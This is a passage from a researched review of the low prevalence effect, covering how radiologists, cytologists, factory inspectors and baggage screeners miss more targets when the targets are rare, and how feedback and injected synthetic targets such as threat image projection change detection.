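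The difference in setting is harder to rule out as a cause of the extra misses. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain them, because radiologists should try harder when they think a real patient is involved. This is a good argument against carelessness in the clinic, but errors also had different consequences in the two settings. In the clinic, a false alarm means calling back a healthy woman for more tests. In the laboratory it has no such consequence, so radiologists had less reason to avoid false alarms there, whatever the prevalence. A miss in the laboratory harms nobody either, but radiologists who know that researchers are counting missed cancers may still want to avoid one.

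Another mammography study shows that the setting can affect performance in the opposite direction. *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared radiologists' readings of the same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory, and found that they did better and differed less from one another in the clinic. If laboratories generally make radiologists read worse, the 18-point gap in Boston understates the effect of prevalence. But the conflict between the two studies could also mean that the effect of the setting varies with the hospital and the task, in which case nobody can say how much it widened or narrowed the gap.

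Evans and colleagues could not easily have avoided the problem. Radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer, or even one in ten. A laboratory test at 1% prevalence would have required 5,000 cases to include the same 50 cancers. The researchers suggest that future studies insert the same cases both into screening and into the follow-up examinations of women with suspicious mammograms, where cancer is naturally more common.

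Evans told AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, that radiologists can detect these cancers, but when cancer is rare they see something suspicious and decide it probably isn't cancer. The figures only partly support this explanation, because the criterion rose by 0.44 but d′ also fell by 0.42. If only the criterion had changed, false alarms would have fallen from 27% to about 10% as misses rose from 12% to 30%. The radiologists' actual false alarm rate in the clinic was 20%.

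However, that rate comes from only 50 normal cases, too few to rule out a true rate of 10%, so the fall in d′ may be due to chance. If the fall is real, the unequal widths of the bell curves do not explain it, because applying Buser's correction for them to these figures, with the same value of s, gives a larger drop, from 1.87 to 1.27. In that case, some of the extra misses may be lesions that radiologists never looked at, or looked at too briefly, rather than lesions they saw and dismissed.

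The criterion also rose much less than low prevalence alone would justify. For a reader with a d′ of 1.8 who considers both errors equally bad, the best criterion rises by about 2.6 between 50% and 1% prevalence, six times the observed rise. A reader who set the criterion this way in a screening clinic would find hardly any cancers. The radiologists either gave far more weight to a missed cancer in the clinic than in the laboratory, or kept much the same habits in both.

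### The ROC curve and the studies that found no effect

In 2003, two years before the experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, David Gur and colleagues looked for a prevalence effect in radiology and reported that they could not detect one. Fourteen readers, some in training and others qualified radiologists, judged chest images for nodules (small round spots that may be cancer), interstitial disease (damage to the tissue between the air sacs) and pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung). The study used five levels of prevalence, ranging from 21% to 2% for nodules and from 28% to 3% for interstitial disease.

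Gur and colleagues measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Readers in such a study rate how confident they are that an image shows the disease. To draw the curve, the researchers treat each rating in turn as the cut-off for saying "target" and plot the resulting hit rate against the false alarm rate. Both rates rise as the cut-off becomes more lenient.

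The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an area of 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. As *Receiver operator characteristic analysis primer* explains, the area does not depend on the threshold the reader chooses. For bell curves of equal width it depends only on d′:

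AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

Here Φ is the inverse of z and gives the share of the area under the standard bell curve that lies below a given point. A reader with a d′ of 2 has an AUC of 0.92. If this reader's criterion is 0, they miss 16% of targets and raise false alarms on 16% of images without a target. If the criterion rises to 1, the miss rate rises to 50% and the false alarm rate falls to 2%, but the AUC stays at 0.92.

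An unchanged AUC is therefore compatible with a large increase in misses, as Evans and colleagues point out about Gur's result. But it is evidence against some explanations of the misses. If rarity made radiologists stop looking before they reached a nodule, they would rate that image low. Some images with nodules would then rank below images without them, and the AUC would fall. A steady AUC suggests that Gur's readers did not overlook many more abnormalities when these were rare.

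We need to look at the ratings to find out whether the criterion had shifted. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007) went back to the data and did this in *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*. The table shows the paper's average confidence ratings at the highest and lowest prevalence, and the gap between them.

| Abnormality | Prevalence | Rating when absent | Rating when present | Gap |
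|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstitial disease | 28% | 17.4 | 34.8 | 17.4 |
| Interstitial disease | 3% | 21.1 | 38.8 | 17.7 |
| Nodule | 21% | 15.4 | 52.6 | 37.2 |
| Nodule | 2% | 20.1 | 57.6 | 37.5 |
| Pneumothorax | 21% | 4.7 | 59.8 | 55.1 |
| Pneumothorax | 2% | 6.0 | 61.7 | 55.7 |

Readers gave higher ratings when disease was rarer, both to images that showed it and to images that didn't, and the trend was statistically reliable. The gap between the two sets of ratings hardly changed, which fits the steady AUC. If these readers had reported every image above a fixed rating, they would have missed fewer abnormalities at low prevalence and raised more false alarms, the reverse of the low prevalence effect. Evans and colleagues cite the reanalysis as consistent with a criterion shift, but they do not mention that the shift was in the wrong direction to explain their result.

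The ROC argument shows that the two findings can both be true, but it does not show that a stricter criterion was hidden in Gur's data. A confidence rating may not correspond to a decision. A radiologist may rate a shadow at 58 instead of 53 because it stands out in a dull series, yet still want more evidence before calling a patient back. The upward drift in ratings also resembles the way people called more dots blue when blue dots became rare and they got no feedback. It is unclear whether the two shifts have the same cause.

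An older comparison of lung cancer studies suggests that radiologists use a stricter criterion when cancer is rare. Kundel (2000), in *Disease prevalence and the index of detectability*, surveyed 12 studies of chest X-rays in which between about one and 476 of every 1,000 people had cancer. Across the studies, d′ ranged from 3.9 at low prevalence to 1.4 at high prevalence. Kundel proposed that this difference came from a stricter criterion at low prevalence, which raises d′ when the bell curves have unequal widths, rather than from a better ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue. His estimate of the ratio of the widths, about 0.6, is close to the one for baggage screening. But the 12 studies examined different patients, and the cancers may have been harder to see in some than in others.

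### What readers expect to find

Radiologists also learn how common a disease is from the other cases they read. In *Context Bias* (1996), Egglin and Feinstein examined this influence using pulmonary arteriograms, which are X-ray images of the lung arteries taken after a dye injection. Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues review this research in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making* (2016). They list work on pulmonary arteriograms, mammograms and injured ankles among the studies that found more misses or lower confidence at low prevalence, and they describe the evidence from chest X-rays as weaker. A 2011 systematic review found only three imaging studies of any kind that varied prevalence experimentally.

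Changing the mix of cases also changes which images people read, so researchers can instead keep the images the same and change only what they tell the readers. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search* (2011), Reed, Ryan and colleagues showed 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest X-rays twice. Fifteen of the images contained lesions. The researchers told one group to expect nine abnormal images in one session and 15 in the other, and a second group to expect 15 and then 22. They told a third group the true number before only one session.

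In one experiment, radiologists looked at more places in each image and spent longer on it when they expected more lesions, but ROC analysis showed no reliable change in accuracy. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* combines this experiment with a similar one that Reed and others published later. It reports that radiologists spent 8 to 10 seconds on a normal image at the lowest expected prevalence and 17 to 18 seconds at the highest.

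This is strong evidence that expectations affect how long experts search, but weaker evidence that the shorter search does no harm, because each group had only about seven radiologists and 15 abnormal images, and the AUC does not measure changes in criterion. The expected prevalences, between 30% and 73%, were also much too high to represent screening. Lowering the prevalence p from 50% to 30% raises ln((1 − p)/p), the prevalence term in the formula for the best criterion, by 0.85, while lowering it from 50% to 1% raises the term by 4.6.

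Fanshawe and colleagues tried the same approach with CT colonography, in which a computer turns a body scan into a video that moves through the colon. Thirteen trainee radiologists watched ten 30-second videos and clicked the mouse when they saw a polyp, a growth that can become cancerous. Five videos contained one. The trainees watched all ten videos three times, believing they were different videos each time, from populations with a prevalence of 20%, 50% or 80%.

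| Prevalence that trainees were told | Polyps found | Polyp-free videos with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 28% |
| 50% | 86% | 40% |
| 80% | 75% | 40% |

The trainees found fewer polyps when they expected 20% prevalence than when they expected 50%, as the low prevalence effect predicts. They also found fewer at 80% than at 50%, but that difference was not reliable. Two difficult videos produced most of the variation in the number of polyps found. The trainees' eyes reached a polyp in about half a second whatever prevalence they had been told to expect, and they could not shorten the search because the video ran at a fixed speed. If the fall at 20% is real, it more likely came from how they judged the polyps than from a failure to look at them.

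Expectations about disease can also come from a doctor's everyday work. Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *Hip fracture or not?*, sent medical practitioners in Taiwan two sets of 50 hip X-rays, one with fractures in 80% of the images and the other in 20%. Radiologists, orthopaedic specialists and emergency doctors, who see hip fractures in their work, missed 19.7% of the fractures in the 80% set and 23.6% in the 20% set. Medical students and doctors from other fields missed more in the 80% set (27.9%) than in the 20% set (24.6%).

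Zhang and colleagues found that the criterion shifted differently in the two groups, but neither group's shift was reliable when tested alone. Most of the images differed between the two sets, so a few difficult fractures in one set could account for a change of three or four points. Participants chose when and in what order to complete the sets, and more than half of those who did the high-prevalence set also did the other one. The study is therefore weak evidence that rarity affects experts and non-experts in opposite ways.

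A disease's danger may matter as much to experts as its rarity. Zhang and colleagues describe two experiments by Nakashima and others in which radiologists and people without medical training searched for several kinds of lung lesion. In one experiment, 40% of the images showed bullae, which are air pockets and usually less serious, and only 2% showed cancers. Radiologists still missed a larger share of the less serious lesions than of the serious ones. This is consistent with the formula for the best criterion, in which the great harm of missing a cancer can offset its rarity. People who do not know which lesions are dangerous lack this reason to look harder for the rare kind.

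### Cells, skin lesions and feedback

Some medical tasks involve judging a single object instead of searching a large image. In 2011 Evans, Tambouret and colleagues tested cytologists, who examine cells under a microscope for signs of disease, on images from cervical screening. The cytologists made more errors of the kind found in other searches for rare targets, even though nobody told them whether their answers were right. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) think that the cytologists' knowledge of how rare abnormal cells usually are probably influenced their decisions.

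Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe tested how far experts depend on feedback to adjust to prevalence. Twenty-five briefly trained novices and 21 professionals, mostly laboratory technologists, saw one cell at a time for two seconds and decided whether it was a blast cell, an immature white blood cell that often indicates leukaemia. In each half of the experiment, blast cells made up 50% of the first 120 images and 20% of the next 240. Participants received feedback after every answer in one half and none in the other, and nobody told them the prevalence.

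With feedback, both professionals and novices became stricter about calling a cell a blast when blast cells became rarer, but the professionals' criterion shifted less. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed reliably. Sensitivity was mostly stable. The professionals were right about 80% of the time, compared with 68% for the novices. With feedback, the criterion shifted similarly for professionals who examined more than 1,000 blood samples a year and those who examined fewer than 500.

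The professionals were also strict from the start. Among people who began without feedback, at 50% prevalence, the average criterion (c) was 0.04 for novices and 0.37 for professionals. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the professionals brought this strictness from laboratories where blast cells are uncommon, though the researchers do not know the actual prevalence there. If so, low prevalence may still affect experts in their jobs, even though their criterion did not shift without feedback in the study.

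A strict standard can also persist after prevalence rises. Participants who did the half with feedback first ended it at 20% prevalence, then immediately saw 120 images at 50% prevalence without feedback. Their criteria stayed high throughout, at 0.89 for novices and 0.55 for professionals. A technologist who moves from a general clinic to a cancer hospital might similarly keep treating blast cells as rare until someone points out the misses. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, experts in clinics receive only partial feedback at best.

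People can adjust to prevalence without feedback if they are told what it is. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of cells, Trueblood and others announced the prevalence before each series of images and gave no feedback. Both novices and experts became less willing to call a cell a blast cell when blast cells were rare. In a drift diffusion analysis, the two groups appeared to do this in different ways. Novices mainly started each decision closer to "not a blast cell", while experts accumulated evidence differently, as though the prevalence changed how they evaluated the cells.

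In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) found a similar effect of feedback with skin lesions. Using an app for image-labelling contests, 803 people made more than 300,000 judgements over six days. In each contest, they judged whether each of 80 images showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Melanomas made up 50% of the images in some contests and 20% in others. With feedback, participants became stricter about calling an image a melanoma at the lower prevalence, missed more melanomas and answered 76 milliseconds sooner. Without feedback, their average criterion for calling an image a melanoma hardly changed, from 0.34 at 50% prevalence to 0.31 at 20%.

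The effect of feedback carried over to the next contest. After a contest with feedback, people were stricter if prevalence had been low and more lenient if it had been high. This was true even when the contests were more than two hours apart, and the effect did not fade in the second half of the later contest. Contests without feedback had no consistent effect on the next one. Wolfe compares the effect to learning a fact, which people do not forget within minutes or hours.

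The skin-lesion study provides little evidence about specialists, because only one of the participating doctors was a dermatologist. The 54 doctors as a group did no better than people without medical experience. Medical students did best, perhaps because they had studied skin lesions recently. The lowest prevalence tested in both the melanoma and blast cell experiments was 20%, which is dozens of times higher than the prevalence of cancer in breast screening.

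### The size of the effect in clinical work

It is fairly certain that medical experts also show the effect. Professionals have shown it when examining mammograms, cervical cells and blood cells, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in the criterion shift between searches of medical images and searches of baggage, everyday objects or letters. The more recent experiments with experts add evidence about feedback and experience, but they used prevalences too high for estimating how many more cancers radiologists miss in screening. The most direct estimate here is still the 18-point gap that Evans and colleagues measured, but it comes from a single hospital practice and includes any effect of the setting.

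If prevalence caused the whole gap and the gap held for ordinary patients, readers would miss about one extra cancer for every 1,850 women screened, at the 0.3% prevalence that Evans and colleagues give. With the margin of error on the gap, the range is about one in 1,100 to one in 6,700. The true figure for ordinary screening could also differ because the researchers deliberately included cancers that an earlier reader had missed, and a stricter standard may affect those cancers most.

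The radiologists' false alarm rate was seven points higher in the laboratory. If they read the same way in screening, they would find more cancers but also recall about 70 more healthy women per 1,000, or roughly 130 for each additional cancer found. That ratio is very uncertain, because the difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

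## Factory inspection

Factory inspectors check products for defects and decide whether to pass or reject them. They mostly do this by eye, but *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks* (Embrey, 1976) also describes inspectors who listened to vacuum cleaners for faults and rolled needles under their palms to check that they were straight.

A conveyor often sets the pace of inspection, and an inspector working at one cannot finish sooner by giving up early on each item, as a baggage screener can. *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* describes seven studies, which gave similar results whatever the product. According to Embrey, inspectors with more time per item rejected more of the faulty items but also more of the good ones. The ergonomist Colin Drury explained this by dividing inspection into two stages. The inspector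 first searches until a possible defect turns up or time runs out. If one turns up, the inspector then decides whether it is bad enough to reject the item. On a fast belt, inspectors never see many of the defects, but they also see fewer of the harmless marks they might have mistaken for defects.

Defects also come in many kinds and degrees. In one fabric factory that Embrey mentions, some inspectors rejected 53% of the cloth and others in the same group only 13%, because nobody had told some of them that the specification allowed a tolerance of three millimetres. An inspector who misses a defect may therefore have failed to see it, or may have seen it and considered it acceptable. The standard can also change with the market, as when a sales manager asks inspectors to be more or less strict about certain faults.

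The defect rate can change, for instance when a machine develops a fault or an inspector moves to another production line. In Embrey's laboratory experiments, people adjusted their criterion for calling an item defective to a new defect rate between sessions if they received feedback, and within a session if they had been warned of the change. An inspector who gets neither feedback nor a warning may keep using a criterion that suited the previous rate.

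### Experiments that varied the defect rate

Harris (1968) gave four groups of inspectors a scanning task, with a different defect rate for each group. Groups with lower defect rates found a smaller share of the defective items. Baker and Schuck later calculated d′ from the same data, found no reliable difference between the groups and concluded that Harris was wrong to say that accuracy had declined. Embrey points out that a stricter criterion would explain both results. He adds that Baker and Schuck did not check whether the bell curves for good and defective items were equally wide, so the steady d′ could be misleading, as in baggage screening. Embrey does not give the size of the fall in Harris's study, which matters more to a factory than its direction.

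Fox and Haslegrave (1969) set out to test an earlier laboratory finding in an industrial setting, where inspectors checked screws for several kinds of fault. The finding was that detection depends on the share of items that are defective, not on the number of defects per hour. If that is right, doubling the speed of a belt will not offset the effect of rarity, even though twice as many defects pass the inspector each hour.

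When the screws lay still, the detection rate rose linearly with the defect rate. When they moved past on a conveyor, the detection rate did not differ reliably between defect rates. Embrey suspects that the speed of the belt, 52 feet a minute, masked the effect of the defect rate. At that speed, an inspector who can see half a metre of belt has about two seconds to spot a faulty screw. Alternatively, inspectors may have ended their search of the still screws early when defects were rare, but had no reason to do so on the conveyor.

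Other results make it hard to choose between these explanations. Embrey cites a simulated ball-bearing inspection by Sosnowy (1967) in which the defect rate mattered only at a very fast pace, 240 items a minute. Fox and Haslegrave found nearly the opposite. Colquhoun and Baddeley's fixed-pace displays also produced the low prevalence effect, so inspectors at a conveyor may be just as prone to it as those who set their own pace.

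In a study by Wallack and Adams (1969), inspectors' criterion did not follow the defect rate. Seven inspectors checked lots of 260 electrical cables for damaged conductors, with 5%, 15%, 25% or 35% of the cables defective. The researchers assigned equal penalties to misses and false alarms, so the best criterion (β) was the ratio of good cables to defective ones, which was 19 for the 5% lot and about 1.9 for the 35% lot. The inspectors' average β did not consistently fall as the defect rate rose, and it was furthest from the best value at the lowest defect rate.

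This is weak evidence against a criterion shift. The inspectors had trained on lots with 15% to 80% defective cables, so they had no practice with the lowest defect rate. The penalties were only points on paper. The 5% lot contained just 13 defective cables, so each miss raised an inspector's miss rate by almost eight percentage points.

### Feedback in a glassworks

*An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* (Drury and Addison, 1973) used ten months of records from glassworks inspectors who checked every item. Embrey identifies the product as colour television tubes. Special examiners then re-inspected samples of both the passed and the rejected tubes. After 12 weeks, the factory moved the examiners closer to the inspectors on the line, so that the inspectors learned the re-inspection results much sooner.

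The samples allowed Drury and Addison to estimate the miss rate without knowing in advance which tubes were faulty. Let A be the share of tubes that the inspectors pass, y the share of passed tubes that are faulty and x the share of rejected tubes that are good. Then

defect rate = A × y + (1 − A) × (1 − x)

hit rate = (1 − A) × (1 − x) / defect rate

false alarm rate = (1 − A) × x / (1 − defect rate)

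Suppose inspectors pass 900 of 1,000 tubes, and the examiners find that 2% of the passed tubes are faulty and 30% of the rejected ones are good. The inspectors missed 18 faulty tubes and caught 70, so the defect rate is 8.8%, the hit rate is about 80% and the false alarm rate is about 3%.

After the change, d′ rose and the share of faults that inspectors missed fell by half. Drury and Addison also found that inspectors caught a smaller share of the faults when the incoming glass had fewer of them.

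The study partly separates the effects of feedback and incoming quality. Drury and Addison examined the effect of incoming quality both before and after the change in feedback, so that change does not explain why detection fell as quality improved. A change in the defect rate probably does not explain the improvement after the examiners moved either, because it should mainly affect the criterion, whereas d′ rose.

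Neither result comes from a controlled experiment. No comparison group kept the slow feedback, so other changes at about the same time could have contributed. The examiners who provided the feedback also decided which tubes counted as faulty. Part of the rise in d′ may therefore have come from inspectors learning to agree with the examiners, which helps the factory only if the examiners classify tubes correctly.

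The defect rate varied for reasons the researchers did not control. If weeks with more defects also had larger, more obvious ones, inspectors would have caught a greater share of them even if prevalence had no effect. The researchers also calculated the defect rate and the hit rate from the same samples, so an error in one affects the other. They pooled the inspectors' results, which could hide a few people who missed far more than the rest.

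Drury and Addison concluded that the inspectors were trying to keep the percentage of faulty tubes leaving the factory constant. Embrey adds that the factory judged inspectors partly by this percentage. But the results after feedback became faster also fit the formula for the best criterion, whereas the earlier results did not. The faster feedback may have given inspectors a better idea of how many faults were coming through, or of how seriously the examiners took each kind of error.

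Feedback seems to have helped inspectors recognise faults, which reduces misses at any defect rate. But by showing them how rare faults were, it could also have made them less willing to report one in weeks with few defects, which would increase misses. Feedback had this effect in the laboratory experiments on coloured dots and blood cells.

### Sandia's inspectors

Judi See, a human factors researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, reviewed inspection research going back to the 1950s. In *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014), See reports that error rates of 20% to 30% are common and that misses are more frequent than false alarms. In *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, See, Drury and colleagues list the defect rate, pacing and the type of defect among ten task features that affect inspectors' performance.

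For *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, See then had 82 inspectors from across the US nuclear weapons complex check 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, but also 35% of the good ones. These rates give a d′ of about 1.4 and a criterion of −0.33, close to the Boston radiologists' −0.28 in their laboratory session.

The experiment did not compare different defect rates, so it provides no direct evidence on the low prevalence effect. Inspectors also probably could not work this way in production. If ten of every 1,000 parts were defective, they would throw away nearly 350 good parts to catch eight or nine bad ones. A factory would probably press them to reject fewer parts, and they would then miss more defects than the test suggests.

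Other recent measurements have the same limitation. *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy* describes a test in which three people each inspected 16 vials of injectable medicine, some containing glass particles, fibres or fragments of stopper. There were four kinds of defect, so at least a quarter of the vials were defective, far more than a real pharmacy could accept. Such a test can compare inspection methods, but it may overstate the detection rate in everyday work.

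The industry also uses rules of thumb for the efficacy of manual inspection that do not mention the defect rate, so managers cannot use them to predict performance when defects become much rarer. In R&D World, Jesse Adamczyk, who leads a Sandia project on AI-assisted inspection of ceramic parts, puts the efficacy at roughly 80% and blames tiredness and mistakes for the shortfall. *Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification* gives a range of 50% to 80% for machined products.

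The direct factory evidence on defect rate is about half a century old. Harris, Fox and Haslegrave, and Drury and Addison all found that inspectors caught a smaller share of defects when defects were rarer, though there was an exception at the conveyor and one field study lacked controls. This evidence makes it likely that detection falls in many factories when defects are rarer, but it does not show how large the fall would be in any one of them.

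### When the process improves

When a factory makes fewer defective products, its inspectors may miss a larger share of them. Suppose 500 of every 10,000 items are defective, and a test shows that inspectors catch 90% of them, so 50 get through. Better machines then reduce the number of defective items to 50 in 10,000. A manager who still relies on the 90% figure expects five to get through. If the detection rate has fallen to 60%, 20 get through, which is fewer than before but four times as many as the manager expects.

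The inspectors would not see the problem in their own records. They now reject 30 defective items. Dividing 30 by the old detection rate of 90% gives an estimate of 33 defective items in the batch, but there were 50. The process therefore appears to have improved more than it did. People who review the work of AI agents could make the same mistake as the agents improve.

Drury and Addison thought that inspectors aim for a constant percentage of faulty items among those they pass. If so, customers may see no improvement. The table, which ignores false alarms, shows what would happen if inspectors kept this percentage at 1%.

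| Incoming items that are defective | Miss rate | Defective items passed per 1,000 inspected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9 |
| 5% | 19% | 10 |
| 2% | 49% | 10 |
| 1% | 100% | 10 |

If 1% of incoming items are defective, inspectors could meet the performance target by passing everything. Real inspectors are unlikely to go that far, but a target that was hard to meet when the process was poor can become very easy once the process improves.

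*Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control* notes that some plans for inspecting samples of a batch allow for inspectors' errors but usually assume constant error rates. In many studies, however, those rates changed with the quality of the incoming items.

Detection can also fall because the mix of defects changes. In See's preliminary results, accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90%, depending on the type of defect. For example, if inspectors catch 90% of an obvious defect and 50% of an equally common subtle one, they catch 70% overall. If new machines eliminate the obvious defect, the overall rate drops to 50%, even if the inspectors work as before.

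Inspecting the same batch twice creates a similar problem, because the first inspection removes many of the defects. As a result, detection falls at each further stage, which *Pairing Human and Machine Vision in Industrial Inspection Tasks* (1993) calls the fault rate effect. In an example Embrey cites, a first inspection of ball bearings found 63% of the defects and a second found another 16%. For every 100 original defects, the second inspection therefore caught 16 of the remaining 37, or about 43%. Rarity may explain some of the drop from 63%, but the remaining defects were probably also harder to see.

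A factory must measure detection again to find out whether it has fallen, and this gets harder as defects become rarer. In the example with the new machines, about one in 500 items that the inspectors pass is defective, so a second examiner would have to check thousands of passed items to get a reasonable estimate. Adding known defective items to the line would give an estimate sooner.

Drury writes in his contribution to the paper with See that human detection becomes ineffective when only about one item in a million is defective. Even at 240 items a minute, an inspector would encounter one defect in roughly 70 hours. Factories with such low defect rates instead monitor measurements of the process. If the average diameter of a part begins to drift, engineers can infer that defects are becoming more likely and correct the machine before anyone finds a bad part.

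## Injecting synthetic targets

A factory can slip known defective items onto the line to check whether its inspectors still catch defects. These injected targets also make defects less rare for the inspectors, which should help them find the real ones. Airports have injected targets for both purposes for more than 20 years, through threat image projection (TIP).

### How threat image projection works

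Threat image projection (TIP) draws on a library of X-ray images of threats. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), studied four years of records from a European airport with two libraries, one for each type of X-ray machine. Each library held about 1,000 images, at least 600 of bombs and the rest of guns, knives and other items. Each item was shown from four angles. QinetiQ, a British defence contractor, manages the set of items for cabin baggage in the United Kingdom and reviews the images in each library for quality, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

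During normal work, the software inserts an artificial threat at a random position in a small share of the bag images (2.9% at the European airport). A screener who suspects a threat presses a button. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes three messages that the software can show. One confirms that the screener has found an artificial threat, and another appears if the screener fails to report one within a set time. The third appears when the screener reports a threat in a bag without an artificial one, and that bag then goes for a further search. After finding an artificial threat, the screener has to examine the image again without it to check for real ones.

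The system records each hit and miss under the screener's user ID, and airports often total the results every six months. European rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their results.

Screeners of cabin baggage usually sit next to the X-ray machine and would notice an image of someone else's bag, so TIP has to insert the threat into the image of the passenger's own bag. Screeners of hold baggage often cannot see the bags, so TIP can show them a complete image of a bag with a threat inside, which staff can check for realism beforehand. It can also show images of harmless bags to measure false alarms.

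### How many targets to add

Suppose that N items have a prevalence of p, and someone adds K further items that each contain a target. The new prevalence is

(pN + K) / (N + K)

If 1,000 items contain ten targets, adding 100 synthetic targets as new items raises prevalence from 1% to 10% (110 targets in 1,100 items). If the synthetic targets are instead inserted into existing target-free items, as in cabin baggage screening, the total stays at 1,000 and only 90 are needed to reach 10%. The table shows how many injected targets are needed to reach other prevalences.

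| Prevalence wanted | Targets needed as extra items | Targets needed in existing items |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 10 |
| 5% | 42 | 40 |
| 10% | 100 | 90 |
| 25% | 320 | 240 |
| 50% | 980 | 490 |

Raising prevalence to 50% by adding items that contain synthetic targets would almost double the number of items to inspect. Placing the targets in existing items avoids this, but screeners still have to inspect every bag again after finding an artificial threat in it.

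With TIP at 2.9%, threats are still rare by laboratory standards. But if one bag in 615,000 contains a gun, as American officers' finds suggest, screeners see nearly 18,000 artificial threats for every real gun. Injecting them lowers the prevalence term in the formula for the best criterion, ln((1 − p)/p), from 13.3 to 3.5, whereas raising prevalence from 10% to 25% lowers it only from 2.2 to 1.1. So even a low rate of injection could make screeners much more willing to report a threat, if they respond to artificial threats as they would to real ones.

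Injecting synthetic targets makes people search as though real targets were more common than they are. This produces more false alarms than the real prevalence would justify, so injection is worth doing only if a miss is much more harmful than a false alarm.

### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tested several ways to reduce the low prevalence effect in simulated baggage screening. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe the one that worked best. After 300 practice trials, observers judged 1,000 bags at 2% prevalence without feedback. The experimenters interrupted this series with ten bursts of 40 bags, in which half the bags contained a weapon and observers received feedback. Observers therefore saw 200 weapons in the bursts and 20 among the other 1,000 bags.

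Observers missed about the same share of weapons at 2% prevalence as in the bursts. But they also raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts mainly made their criterion less strict. Caruso and colleagues suggest that observers used the bursts to estimate how common weapons were overall, because they received feedback only during the bursts.

Making another object common is not enough to reduce misses of a rare target. Observers missed guns that appeared in 1% of bags just as often when a water bottle appeared in 44% of them. According to Chen and Howe, observers found a rare tool more often when another tool was common, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes only the bursts as successful.

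Wolfe and colleagues tested newly trained airport officers on five sets of bags in 2013, and the fourth set was one such burst. According to Chen and Howe, it made the officers' criterion more lenient in that set and the next, and raised their d′, though practice may explain some of the gain. A burst had the same two effects on cytologists in the 2011 study by Evans and others.

It is unclear how often people would need a burst. Chen and Howe write that the effects wear off over a few dozen trials, or less than ten minutes for a screener checking five bags a minute. But in Wolfe's contests with images of skin lesions, the effect of a high-prevalence contest with feedback lasted more than two hours.

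To avoid the problem, Chen and Howe mixed the injected targets throughout the series. They wanted an alternative to the system at Breast Screen Victoria in Australia, where two radiologists read every mammography case and a third decides if they disagree. If only one radiologist read each case, the time saved could be used to read injected cases with known cancers.

Chen and Howe tried this with seven pairs of volunteers, who looked for a faint T in noisy images. A T appeared in 4% of the ordinary images. In one condition, both members of a pair examined every image. In the other, only one person did, and extra images that all contained a T raised prevalence to 44%. By the formula, that takes about 71 extra images per 100 ordinary ones. Chen and Howe told the volunteers about the extra images and gave feedback only on those. Other volunteers then reviewed the images that the first readers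 had marked or disagreed about.

Readers who saw the extra targets averaged 22.8 seconds to answer "no", compared with 13.5 seconds in double reading. In a statistical resampling of the results, the odds that injection gave the higher value were about nine to one for hit rate, six to one for false alarm rate and only three to one for d′. In a second experiment, with fuzzy discs that looked more like tumours, hits and false alarms both rose again with injection and d′ was about equal. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial.

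Injection may still be beneficial, because it was compared with adding a second reader, not with one reader alone. The two methods took about the same time in the first experiment. Two readers at 13.5 seconds each spend 27 seconds on a target-free image. One reader spends about 28 seconds, made up of 22.8 seconds on the image itself and a share of the time spent on the extra images, which take about eight seconds each when the T is found. The volunteers' criterion shifted even though they knew that most of the targets were artificial, which is encouraging for TIP because screeners also know that most of their targets are artificial.

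### Known targets spread through the search

Becker and colleagues ran four experiments with probe trials, the laboratory form of injected targets. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among 11 or 12 offset Ls. Each student did a control block of 250 searches at 10% prevalence without feedback, and another block of 250 ordinary searches plus 50 extra ones. For 50 students, the extra searches were probe trials, which always contained a T and were scattered at random through the block. After the student answered a probe trial, a red circle marked the T for three seconds. The other 52 students did their extra searches together in the middle of the block, with a T in half of them and feedback after each.

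The probe trials raised overall prevalence from 10% to 25% (75 targets in 300 searches). The single burst raised it to about 17%. Students found more of the ordinary targets with either method, and the gains were about equal. They also took longer to answer "no", 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76, which suggests that they searched more thoroughly. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition.

The second experiment tested whether probe trials with one target help people find another. The 160 participants looked for a T or an O among Ls and Qs. In the control block of 150 ordinary searches, each target appeared in 10% of the displays. Another block added 50 probe trials to these searches, and the share of probe trials showing each target varied between groups. The table gives the resulting prevalence of each target, calculated from the design, and the change in its hit rate on ordinary searches.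 The change is in units of the spread among participants, where 0.8 is a large gain and 0.2 is a small one.

| Share of probe trials with this target | Its prevalence in the block with probe trials | Change in hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% | −0.16 (not reliable) |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

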